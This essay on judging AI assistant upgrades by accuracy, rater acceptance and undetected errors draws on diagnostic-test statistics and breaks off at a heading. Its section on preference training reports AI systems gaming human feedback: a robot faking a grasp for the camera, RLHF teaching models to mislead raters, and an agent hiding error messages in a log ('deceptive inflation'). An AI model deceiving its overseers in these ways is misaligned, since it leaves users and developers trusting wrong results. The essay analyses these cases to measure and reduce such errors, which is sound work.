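# Weighing accuracy gains against undetected errors in AI assistants

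## Four outcomes when a person judges an assistant's answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models to answer questions and do tasks that people describe in ordinary language. Developers release new versions every few months and usually judge them by how often they are right. Users can rarely measure this themselves. They decide whether to believe each answer, act on that decision, and accept some wrong ones. A new version may be right more often than the old one but also make errors that are harder to spot, leaving users with more correct answers and more unnoticed errors. Whether it is an improvement depends on the size of each change and on how much harm an unnoticed error does.

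Developers' own measurements show part of this trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, on factual questions answered from memory. The newer model declined to answer less often and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. Counting only correct answers would make it look like an improvement. Its net score, which also accounts for incorrect answers, was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. That score doesn't measure how many of the incorrect answers a user would have believed.

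### Why training can favour convincing errors

One plausible source of convincing errors is the way developers train assistants. Preference training adjusts a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team adjusted the language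 model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

The rankings record what raters prefer, and truth enters only as far as raters can recognise it. The arithmetic of the reward model makes this plain. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and video games, and showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long. They gave each clip x a score r(x) and fitted the scores to the human choices by assuming that

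P(rater prefers x to y) = exp r(x) / (exp r(x) + exp r(y)).

If x scores one point higher than the other answer, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater prefers x. The formula has no term for correctness. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater picks at random, but random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons. Weaknesses that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone, do not cancel out, and the reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

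In an early case described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the people watching as if it were grasping the object. The researchers fixed this fault by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. The remedy is less obvious for written answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that preference training can make people accept more wrong answers while accuracy barely changes.

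Preference training can improve accuracy as well as presentation. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% of the time against 41%). The same kind of training can therefore realistically produce a version that makes fewer errors but whose remaining errors are more persuasive.

### The outcomes and the rates

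An assistant's answer is either correct or wrong, and the person judging it either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. If the person accepts a correct answer, the assistant has helped. If the person rejects a correct answer, they lose the benefit of it. A wrong answer is a detected error if the person rejects it and an undetected error if they accept it. Researchers have names for the two mistakes the person can make. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

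This scheme simplifies by treating acceptance as yes or no, although belief comes in degrees. Wen and colleagues asked their raters for a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that an answer was correct. They counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so a rater who could not decide counted as rejecting the answer.

The scheme also needs a standard of correctness more reliable than the judgement of the person whose errors it is supposed to reveal. Wen and colleagues checked computer programs with an average of 34 tests per problem. They checked answers to questions about a long text against the votes of three to five people who had no time limit. Such standards can also be wrong. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on the kind of document work that financial firms do, and later found an error in the answer key. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third had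 looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key.

Five rates describe how a set of answers divides among the four outcomes.

- Accuracy (a) is the share of all answers that are correct by the trusted standard.
- The approval rate (A) is the share of all answers that raters accept as correct, rightly or wrongly.
- The true acceptance rate (s) is the share of correct answers that raters accept.
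- The false positive rate (f) is the share of wrong answers that raters accept.
- The undetected error share (u) is the number of undetected errors as a share of all answers.

Raters accept a fraction s of the correct answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones, so the share of all answers they accept is A = a × s + (1 − a) × f, where a is the assistant's accuracy. The second term is the undetected error share, u = (1 − a) × f.

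Two hypothetical models illustrate these rates. Model A is 70% accurate, and raters accept 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its successor, Model B, is 78% accurate, and raters accept 95% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Neither model abstains.

| Per 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 630 | 741 |
| Correct and rejected | 70 | 39 |
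| Wrong and accepted (undetected errors) | 120 | 154 |
| Wrong and rejected (detected errors) | 180 | 66 |
| All correct answers | 700 | 780 |
| All accepted answers | 750 | 895 |

Model B looks better on accuracy and approval, the two figures a developer is most likely to have. Accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, and approval rises by 14.5, from 75% to 89.5%. Users accept 111 more correct answers, but they also get 34 more undetected errors. Model B makes 80 fewer errors in total, but raters catch only 66 of them, compared with 180 of Model A's. Raters misjudge about as many answers from each model, 190 for Model A and 193 for Model B, but with Model B they reject fewer correct answers and accept more wrong ones.

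The false positive rate (f) is the share of wrong answers that raters accept. The undetected error share (u) is the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, so it measures how often a bad answer reaches someone who may act on it. Both rise from Model A to Model B, f from 40% to 70% and u from 12% to 15.4%, but they need not move together. If Model B had an accuracy of 90% and the same false positive rate of 70%, it would make 100 errors per 1,000 answers and raters would accept 70 of them, compared with 120 accepted errors for Model A. Users would then encounter fewer undetected errors from Model B, even though its errors would be far more convincing than Model A's. With f at 70%, u falls back to Model A's 12% at an accuracy of about 82.9%.

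The reverse can also happen. An assistant with 50% accuracy and a 30% false positive rate makes errors that people spot more easily than Model A's, but people still miss 150 errors per 1,000 answers because the assistant makes so many. Readers can therefore learn little from a rise or fall in f about how many bad answers people accept, unless the report also gives accuracy.

The invented rates are not extreme. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts said how much they agreed with the system's outputs, some of which contained errors planted by the researchers. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. If every output they let pass counts as accepted, s is 90% and f is 56%, which lies between the values for Model A and Model B. But letting an output pass is a weak form of acceptance. The experts also did not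 always act when they disagreed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one.

Both s and f also depend on the people judging the model's answers. When specialists and non-specialists tried out Mythos 5.1 on biology and chemistry tasks, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while other users carried them forward. Some of those errors put quantities off by a factor of ten or more. The same model can therefore have a low false positive rate among experts and a high one among the public, so a figure for f means little without a description of who judged the answers and how much time they had.

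### Why a detected error usually costs less

A person who sees that an answer is wrong can ask again, look the matter up or do the work unaided, losing some time and perhaps getting annoyed. If the person doesn't notice the error and uses the answer, the harm depends on what the answer was for. Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability* reports that, nearly four years after the launch of ChatGPT, no month passes without another lawyer finding text invented by AI in a court filing. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI, was fired for publishing quotations that an AI had made up. If the lawyers or the reporter had noticed these errors in time, they would have lost a few minutes correcting them.

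*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference formally for a worker who hands a task to an AI system. If the worker detects an error, they redo the task, which takes effort C and succeeds with probability p. If they miss the error, the task fails. With a benefit b from success and a loss ℓ from failure, catching one error is worth p × (b + ℓ) − C. In the paper's illustrative numbers, b is 8, ℓ is 6, p is 0.75 and C is at most 5, so catching an error is worth at least 5.5 units to the worker. It is worth at least 18 to the employer, who has more at stake (a benefit of 14 and a loss of 12) and bears only 30% of the worker's effort. However, the worker decides how carefully to check, and may sensibly check less than the employer would like.

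The formula also shows why the rule has exceptions. Noticing an error brings no gain when redoing the work takes more effort than a correct result is worth, as with a slightly wrong date in a note that nobody will read again.

Detecting errors takes time, and people spend it checking correct answers as well as wrong ones. Axios points out that double-checking can use up the hours that the tool saved. In Ahuja's tests, a reviewer who wanted to leave no more than 1% of items wrong had to inspect everything from a tool that gave no indication of its confidence. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the reviewer could skip about half, though in 3 of 20 set-ups more than 1% of items were still wrong. Model A's lower false positive rate might therefore reflect errors that are easier to see, or users who spend longer checking. In the second case, part of its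 advantage comes from extra checking time that the table leaves out.

A retry carries a further risk, because the next answer may be wrong too, and this time the person may accept it. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) works out the case of a system that produces answers one at a time and stops at the first one a checker accepts. In the notation used here, the chance of ending up with an undetected error after at most n attempts is

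(u / A) × [1 − (1 − A)^n].

The chance that a person ends up accepting a wrong answer from Model A is 12% with a single attempt and 15% with one retry, and it approaches 16% if the person keeps asking until an answer seems right. For Model B the figures are 15.4%, 17.0% and 17.2%. Retries therefore close most of the gap in undetected errors between the two models. They also reverse Model B's lead in correct answers. A person who keeps asking ends up accepting a correct answer 84% of the time with Model A and 82.8% with Model B. If retries had no drawbacks, Model A would be the better assistant on both measures.

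That result assumes that each new attempt has the same chances as the first. An assistant that has made a mistake may well repeat it when the person asks again. Repeating an easily seen mistake adds no undetected error, but it takes more of the user's time and brings them no closer to a correct answer, so retries would make up less of Model A's shortfall than the formula suggests.

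## Why accuracy and approval cannot settle the question

Suppose a developer knows only that Model A is 70% accurate and that raters accept 75% of its answers. These two figures leave the number of undetected errors open. If raters accept every correct answer, correct answers make up 70 of the 75 percentage points and undetected errors the other 5. If raters instead accept every wrong answer, undetected errors make up 30 points and correct answers only 45. The undetected error share (u) can lie anywhere between these extremes. With a for accuracy and A for the approval rate, the general rule is

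max(0, A − a) ≤ u ≤ min(A, 1 − a).

For Model B, with 78% accuracy and 89.5% approval, the undetected error share could be anywhere from 11.5% to 22%. This range lies entirely inside Model A's, so accuracy and approval don't determine whether the share rose or fell. Replacing Model A with Model B could have cut it by as much as 18.5 percentage points or raised it by as much as 17. In the example it rose by 3.4 points, which the developer can learn only by checking accepted answers against a trusted standard.

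If the successor is accurate enough, the bounds do establish that undetected errors fall. Model A must have at least 50 undetected errors per 1,000 answers. A successor with an accuracy above 95% makes fewer than 50 errors per 1,000 answers, so it would have fewer undetected errors than Model A even if users believed every answer.

### What the gap between approval and accuracy measures

A developer might still hope to use the gap between approval and accuracy as a warning sign. Approval exceeds accuracy when raters accept more wrong answers than they reject correct ones:

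A − a = u − a × (1 − s),

where s is the share of correct answers that raters accept. The gap is 5 points for Model A (12 minus 7) and 11.5 points for Model B (15.4 minus 3.9). It grows by 6.5 points, of which 3.4 come from extra undetected errors and 3.1 from raters rejecting fewer correct answers. The second change is good for users. If raters simply stopped rejecting Model A's correct answers, the gap would grow from 5 to 12 points without a single extra undetected error.

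Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general result of this kind for RLHF when the people giving feedback see only part of what an assistant did. They compare the true value of the assistant's behaviour with the value a person would infer from the part they saw. The overestimation error is the amount by which the inferred value exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. On average, inferred value minus true value equals overestimation error minus underestimation error.

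Training on such feedback favours the behaviour with the highest inferred value. If that behaviour looks better than the best available behaviour but is actually worse, people must overestimate its value more, or underestimate it less, than they do for the best behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the observer.

In a toy example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages so that a failed installation leaves a clean log, which they call "deceptive inflation". It can also print a long log that the person doesn't want, just to prove that the installation worked, which they call "overjustification". They also construct cases in which the best behaviour looks better than it is, and others in which an inferior behaviour looks worse than it is. A developer therefore can't reject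 a model merely because people overrate it.

A third figure would close the question. Let e be the share of all answers that raters misjudge in either direction, so that e = u + a × (1 − s). Adding this to the equation for the gap gives

u = (A − a + e) / 2.

For Model A this is (5 + 19) / 2 = 12%, and for Model B it is (11.5 + 19.3) / 2 = 15.4%. The misjudged share isn't useful alone because it barely differs between the two models. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested AI models that check their own answers to questions about medical images, also notes that a high error rate in checking doesn't show whether the checker accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. The models in those tests were far more prone to accept wrong answers than to reject right ones, and the odds of a mistaken check were about 56 times higher when the answer was wrong.

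The formula also shows how much a rise in approval can understate the rise in undetected errors. In one of the question-answering experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval rose by 6 points after preference training, while the share of answers that raters misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Accuracy barely changed, and if it had not changed at all, the share of undetected errors would have risen by 10.8 points, almost twice the rise in approval. The share of answers that were correct but rejected would also have risen, by 4.8 points, which would have held the approval rate down.

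### Putting weights on the four outcomes

Even a developer who knows all four counts needs some way to compare 111 more accepted correct answers with 34 more undetected errors. The usual way is to give each outcome a value and add up. Take the gain from one correct answer that the user accepts as the unit. Let r be the loss from rejecting a correct answer, c the loss from a detected error, and h, the harm weight, the loss from an undetected error. With f for the share of wrong answers that raters accept, the expected utility of one answer is

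U = a × s − r × a × (1 − s) − c × (1 − a) × (1 − f) − h × (1 − a) × f.

In the simplest case, r and c are zero, so a rejected answer leaves the user where they started. Per 1,000 answers, Model A is then worth 630 − 120h and Model B 741 − 154h. The two are equal when 34h = 111, which gives a break-even weight (h*) of about 3.3. If an undetected error does twice as much harm as a correct answer does good, Model B is worth 433 and Model A 390. If it does five times as much, Model A is worth 30 and Model B −29, so users would do better with no assistant than with Model B.

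Rejected answers usually cost something. Model B has 31 fewer rejected correct answers than Model A and 114 fewer detected errors, so the break-even weight becomes

h* = (111 + 31r + 114c) / 34.

It rises to about 5.4 when r and c are both 0.5. Most of the increase comes from c, because c applies to each detected error, and Model A has 180 of these per 1,000 answers while Model B has only 66.

Only part of that advantage is deserved. Model B makes 80 fewer errors, so users have 80 fewer to deal with. The other 34 of the 114 are errors that users no longer catch, and they avoid c on each one only by suffering h instead. The formula handles this correctly as long as it includes both c and h, but a developer who counted only the time users spend correcting errors would treat those 34 missed errors as an improvement.

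If a detected error does more than about 30% as much harm as an undetected one (c/h > 34/114), Model B is the better choice however large h is. This could be true of tasks where most of the harm comes from delay, so a user who spots the mistake is hardly better off than one who misses it. When the user can fix the error with a quick look and a second question, c is a tiny fraction of h and the simple figure of 3.3 is close enough.

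A user who rejects an answer can also end up better off than with no result. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) studies a person who either accepts an AI system's recommendation or does the task unaided. A correct final decision scores 1, a wrong one incurs a penalty, and doing the task alone incurs a deduction for effort. In the paper's main setting, the person working alone is always right and the deduction is 0.5, so every rejected answer ends in a gain of 0.5. In the formula above, r and c are then both −0.5, and the break-even weight for Model B falls to about 1.1. Accepting more of an assistant's answers therefore helps a user with no alternative a good deal, but adds little for one with a reliable alternative. As a result, the same two models can rank differently for a specialist and a beginner, even if the two users judge the answers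 equally well.

Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers to maximise the expected utility of person and machine together instead of accuracy, with mixed results. On hospital records used to predict deaths, a simple model lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy while its expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But when they scored the resulting decisions as simply right or wrong, utility fell on all four real datasets, including the hospital records (from 0.800 to 0.765), and rose clearly only on a dataset they had built to illustrate the idea. Their work shows that the most accurate system need not be the most useful one, but it gives little reason to think that sacrificing accuracy is an easy way to improve results.

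### When the weights do not matter

No choice of positive weights can favour the old model if users accept at least as many correct answers from the new one, and if rejected correct answers, detected errors and undetected errors all stay level or fall. If rejected correct answers and detected errors carry the same penalty, and that penalty is smaller than the one for undetected errors, the new model is better whenever it produces more accepted correct answers and no more undetected errors.

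Model B fails this test because it has more undetected errors than Model A. At an accuracy of about 82.9%, it would have the same number as Model A and do better on every other outcome, so the choice would no longer depend on the harm weight. The table shows how the break-even weight rises as Model B's accuracy approaches that level, with s fixed at 95%, f at 70% and no penalty for rejected answers. For comparison, Model A has 630 accepted correct answers and 120 undetected errors.

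| Model B's accuracy | Correct and accepted, per 1,000 | Undetected errors, per 1,000 | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 713 | 175 | 1.5 |
| 78% | 741 | 154 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 760 | 140 | 6.5 |
| 82% | 779 | 126 | 24.8 |
| 82.9% | 787 | 120 | none: Model B always wins |

Raising accuracy from 78% to 80% doubles the break-even weight, so the weight is very sensitive to small errors in measured accuracy. A test of 1,000 questions that finds an accuracy of 78% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, and from that uncertainty alone the break-even weight could be anywhere from roughly 1.7 to 8.6. A test of that size is far too small to justify reporting h* to one decimal place.

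### Where the sum can go wrong

The formula adds up harms one answer at a time. This is reasonable for many users with separate questions, but it can fail when several answers contribute to one result. For example, suppose a report relies on ten answers and becomes worthless if any of them is an undetected error. If errors occur independently, the report is ruined 72% of the time with Model A and 81% of the time with Model B. The expected number of undetected errors is 28% higher with Model B, but the chance of a ruined report is only about 13% higher, because further errors do no additional harm once the report is worthless. In other settings, harm grows faster than the number of errors. For example, a clinic can cope with one wrong dose a month more easily than twelve in a day.

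Independence matters most where people rely on a second opinion. Suppose two employees ask the same assistant the same question, and harm follows only if both accept a wrong answer. If their outcomes are independent, both accept a wrong answer 1.4% of the time with Model A and 2.4% with Model B. If both receive the same wrong answer and judge it alike, those rates rise to 12% and 15.4%. Without an assumption about how the outcomes are linked, the chance that both accept a wrong answer can be anywhere from zero to u.

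Using a different company's assistant for the second opinion helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to free text. Still, after an upgrade to a more accurate Model B, a rival assistant may be more likely to repeat the errors that remain.

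Correlation doesn't change the expected number of undetected errors, so as long as harms add up, it doesn't change the break-even weight either. It does change who suffers the errors and how many occur together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower total welfare, because everyone fails on the same cases. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although the number of interviews was the same.

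Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, answer that this sort of result proves less than it seems to. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, though they may be different people. This reply is weaker for assistants, because nothing similar limits how many people an assistant can mislead at once. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that faults in a single shared system are easier to find and remove. That point does apply to assistants, since a developer who discovers a common error can correct it for all users together.

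The formula also assumes that every undetected error is equally harmful. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each of 15,000 test questions its own penalty for a wrong answer, based on AI models' judgements of which failures would matter most. They set the median penalty at 2, twice the gain from a correct answer. The average is 5.1 and the highest is almost 105, so one error on the worst question counts as much as about 52 on the median one. Model B beats Model A at a harm weight of 2 but loses at 5.1. The average is the right weight when losses add up, so a developer who bases the weight on a typical error will tend to set it too low. The median of 2 is a convention, though, so the benchmark is better evidence of how much the harm varies between errors than of how large it is.

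The comparison is harder still if the two models fail on different questions, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that Model A's undetected errors each do 2 units of harm on average. Model B is then better only if its undetected errors average less than about 2.28 units. If they were 14% more serious on average than Model A's, that would cancel the benefit of Model B's 111 additional accepted correct answers. Someone would have to read the undetected errors to notice such a difference, because a count doesn't measure how serious they are.

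The rates s and f come from studies, and people may behave differently in ordinary use. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and paid them more for correct judgements ($3 rather than $1.50 for a question). The raters knew their whole job was to decide whether the answer was right. An ordinary user may have all day to check or may never think to, and may become less vigilant as an assistant improves.

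The effect on the comparison is not obvious. If users accept about 55% of Model B's wrong answers instead of 70%, and accept Model A's at the same rate as before, the rise in undetected errors disappears. If users accept every answer, Model B has fewer undetected errors, 220 against Model A's 300. Model A has an advantage only among people who check enough to catch its more obvious mistakes, so the case for keeping an older model because its errors are easier to see is strongest for careful users.

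The last weakness is that the standard of correctness can itself be wrong. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, examined a rapid COVID-19 test that researchers had judged against a laboratory test. In the final study data, the rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. If the laboratory test itself missed 10%, the true figure was between 20% and 23.9%. This understatement can be especially large when the test and the standard tend to make the same mistakes. An assistant's errors are understated in the same way when its wrong answers also appear in the answer key, as in Ahuja's tests. Suppose 20 of Model B's 741 accepted "correct" answers are of this kind, and none of Model A's. Model B then has 721 accepted correct answers and 174 undetected errors, and the break-even weight falls from 3.3 to 1.7.

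### Capping undetected errors instead of weighing them

All these corrections change the calculation but still allow enough small benefits to outweigh any harm. Some people reject that. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) notes that the goal is often to limit the more severe kind of error, rather than to minimise the total harm from all errors. Hedden and Raghavan describe a moral argument by Kathleen Creel with a similar conclusion. She argues that people shut out by hiring algorithms could reasonably reject the system if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce the exclusion without merely moving it onto others. Similarly, a patient harmed by a convincing wrong answer could object that other people's time savings do not compensate for that harm.

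*Neyman-Pearson* classification, a long-established statistical method, fits this view. It sets an upper limit on one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) contrasts this method with minimising a weighted sum of the two errors. For assistants, the rule would be to choose the most accurate model whose undetected error share stays under a ceiling. The developer would keep Model A if the ceiling were 15%, but release Model B if it were 16%.

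The ceiling should be on u rather than f. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a system that chooses among cheap and expensive checkers while keeping the rates of false acceptance and false rejection under set limits. Such limits suit the design of a checker, but a ceiling on f would give strange results as a rule for choosing between assistants. With a limit of 50%, Model A would pass and the 90% accurate version of Model B described earlier would fail, even though that version leaves users with fewer undetected errors.

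The ceiling on u also needs a safety margin. The 2011 paper points out that nobody can observe true error rates, so a method can only provide a limit that holds with high probability. In a study of 1,000 answers, u could measure 12% when its true value is 14%. To be about 95% confident that a model meets a 12% ceiling, a developer would need to measure roughly 10.3% or less in such a study.

Defenders of the weighted sum reply that a ceiling also implies a weight. By keeping Model A under a 15% ceiling, the developer gives up 111 accepted correct answers to avoid 34 undetected errors. Someone who set r and c to zero would do this only if they set the harm weight at 3.3 or more.

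The implied weight becomes exact if the developer can split requests between Models A and B. A ceiling of 13.7% would allow an even split. Raising the ceiling slightly would let more requests go to Model B, adding 111 accepted correct answers for every 34 extra undetected errors. That ratio equals the break-even weight. If the developer cares about accuracy itself, as the ceiling rule states, the ratio is 80 to 34, or about 2.4. Economists call such a ratio a shadow price, which is the value gained by loosening a limit by one unit.

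Lei and colleagues prove this equivalence for a limit on how often a model refuses questions it could have answered. The best policy under that limit is also the best policy when each needless refusal carries a suitable fixed penalty, which is positive only if the policy reaches the limit. Their proof allows policies that choose at random between answering and refusing. The same mathematics applies to a limit on undetected errors if the developer can mix models. If the developer must pick one model for everybody, the choice implies only a lower or upper bound on the weight.

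The reply is right about any single decision, but the implied weight changes between decisions. A hypothetical Model C is 71% accurate, with 640 accepted correct answers and 149 undetected errors per 1,000. Under a 15% ceiling, the rule favors Model C over Model A, accepting 29 more undetected errors for 10 more accepted correct answers. That choice makes sense only if the harm weight is below about 0.34, but the same rule rejects Model B, which makes sense only if the weight is above 3.3, so no fixed weight fits both choices. Under a ceiling, undetected errors count for almost nothing until the total approaches the limit, and are intolerable just beyond it.

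That pattern makes sense if harm jumps at some level, for instance because a regulator would withdraw approval or a hospital could no longer correct mistakes in time. Without such a jump, the rule is hard to defend as protection, since below the limit it allows a great deal of harm for very little benefit. The weighted sum is the better general method, provided the weight is stated openly so that others can dispute it. A ceiling is also justified for a narrow class of severe errors, such as dangerous medical advice, where the average harm is hardest to estimate and the people harmed don't share in the gains.

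A developer may also be able to meet a ceiling by adding more checks. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider a system with an automatic score for each answer, which takes few resources, and a reliable full check, such as inspection by a person, which takes many. In the weighted version of the problem, each full check adds 1 to the total loss and each kind of mistake adds its own penalty. If the score accurately gives the probability that an answer is correct, the best policy rejects answers with low scores, accepts those with high scores and sends the rest for the full check. In the other version, the user sets ceilings on wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and an algorithm adjusts the two cut-off points as results come in. Tighter ceilings can require more full checks, and therefore more labour.

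About 17% of Model B's accepted answers are wrong. To bring u down to 12%, a reliable reviewer who inspected accepted answers at random would need to catch 34 errors per 1,000 answers produced, which would take about 198 checks. Users would keep all 741 accepted correct answers. If rejected answers cause no loss, Model B with these checks beats Model A whenever the burden of one check is less than about 0.56 of the gain from one correct answer. An easily computed score for picking out doubtful answers would reduce the number of checks, but only if it gives convincing errors low marks.

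## Net benefit and other measures from diagnostic testing

Doctors face a similar trade-off when a new diagnostic test is better than the old one in one respect and worse in another. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) give the example of a test with 10% higher specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) and 5% lower sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) than the standard one. Whether to adopt the new test depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to treat someone unnecessarily. Several statistical measures take this into account, and they can be applied to AI assistants by treating the person who judges an answer as the test.

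### The rater as a diagnostic test

A correct answer corresponds to a sick patient, and accepting an answer corresponds to a positive test result. Correctness is paired with sickness because both make action worthwhile, even though one is good and the other is bad. In both cases, a false positive means acting when one shouldn't have.

| Diagnostic term | Meaning for an assistant | Model A | Model B |
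|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Accuracy (a) | 70% | 78% |
| Sensitivity | True acceptance rate (s) | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of wrong answers rejected (1 − f) | 60% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of accepted answers that are correct | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 72.0% | 62.9% |

The positive predictive value matters most to someone who has just accepted an answer. It is slightly lower for Model B, although Model B is right more often. The odds that an answer is correct are 70 to 30 for Model A and 78 to 22 for Model B, which is about 50% higher. Acceptance multiplies these odds by s/f, which is 2.25 for Model A but only 1.36 for Model B, because raters accept so many of Model B's wrong answers. The lower multiplier slightly outweighs Model B's gain in accuracy.

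Choosing the model with the higher positive predictive value would still be a mistake, because a good measure also has to count how many correct answers people accept. A rater who accepted only the ten most obviously correct answers in every thousand would almost never be wrong, but would get little use out of the assistant.

### From Peirce's formula to a threshold

The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed such a measure in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884), during an argument about tornado forecasts. The forecaster John Finley had claimed a success rate above 97%, while one critic credited him with 23%. Because tornadoes are rare, a simple success rate mostly reflects correct forecasts of no tornado. *Finley Tornados*, from the Australian weather and climate research body CAWCR, scores 2,803 of Finley's forecasts at 52% on a measure now named after Peirce and 36%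 on another common measure.

Peirce offered two measures. He called one the "science of the method", and it equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Statisticians now usually call it the Youden index, after a later author, as Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, point out. It is 0.50 for Model A and 0.25 for Model B, but it leaves out both the accuracy of the model and the harm of an error. Peirce's other measure, the "utility of the method", includes them. Rárosi, Boda and colleagues (2019), in *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, write it as

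(profit × TP − loss × FP) / n,

where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of cases. For an assistant, TP counts accepted correct answers and FP counts undetected errors. As Rárosi and colleagues note, the difficulty is that in most medical decisions nobody can measure the profit from a justified operation or the loss from an unnecessary one.

Work on when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain offered a way to avoid this problem. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives rules based on the probability of disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the basic version. Compared with not treating, treatment benefits a sick patient and harms a healthy one. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above the level at which the expected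 benefit equals the expected harm.

The same reasoning applies to a person deciding whether to accept an answer. Let G be what they gain by accepting a correct answer rather than rejecting it, and L what they lose by accepting a wrong one rather than rejecting it. If the answer has probability q of being right, accepting it is worthwhile when q × G is greater than (1 − q) × L. The threshold probability p is the value of q at which the person is indifferent, so

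p × G = (1 − p) × L, and therefore L / G = p / (1 − p).

If a rejected answer leaves the user where they started, G is 1 and L is the harm weight h, so h equals the odds at the threshold, p/(1 − p). Someone who would act on an answer only if it was at least 80% likely to be right treats an undetected error as four times as bad as an accepted correct answer is good. At a 90% threshold the ratio is nine, and at 99% it is 99.

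Vickers and Elkin put these odds into Peirce's formula in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Dividing by the profit leaves only the ratio of loss to profit, which the threshold supplies:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

This is the simplest utility formula for an assistant, with h written as odds. Vickers and Elkin added a more practical way to find the weight. People may struggle to say how many units of harm an error does, but many can say how sure they would need to be before acting. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (2016) suggests asking a doctor for the largest number of patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer. Similarly, one could ask an assistant's user how many accepted answers they would want for each wrong one among them. A user who would tolerate one wrong answer in five has a threshold of 80%. Researchers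 can also survey patients for their thresholds, and some benchmarks give language models a similar threshold for deciding whether to answer.

Sometimes the threshold can be calculated from the known effects of an action. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The benefit and harm are equal for a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

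Medical thresholds are usually low, because missing a disease tends to be worse than treating a healthy person. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* mentions a suggested threshold of 7.5% for starting statins, which implies that a missed case is about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. For an assistant, the serious mistake is usually the false positive, so thresholds will often be well above 50%. In that range, a small change in the threshold changes the harm weight a lot. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% more than doubles the weight, from 9 to 19, so a rough estimate of how sure one needs to be can leave the weight very uncertain.

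### Decision curves

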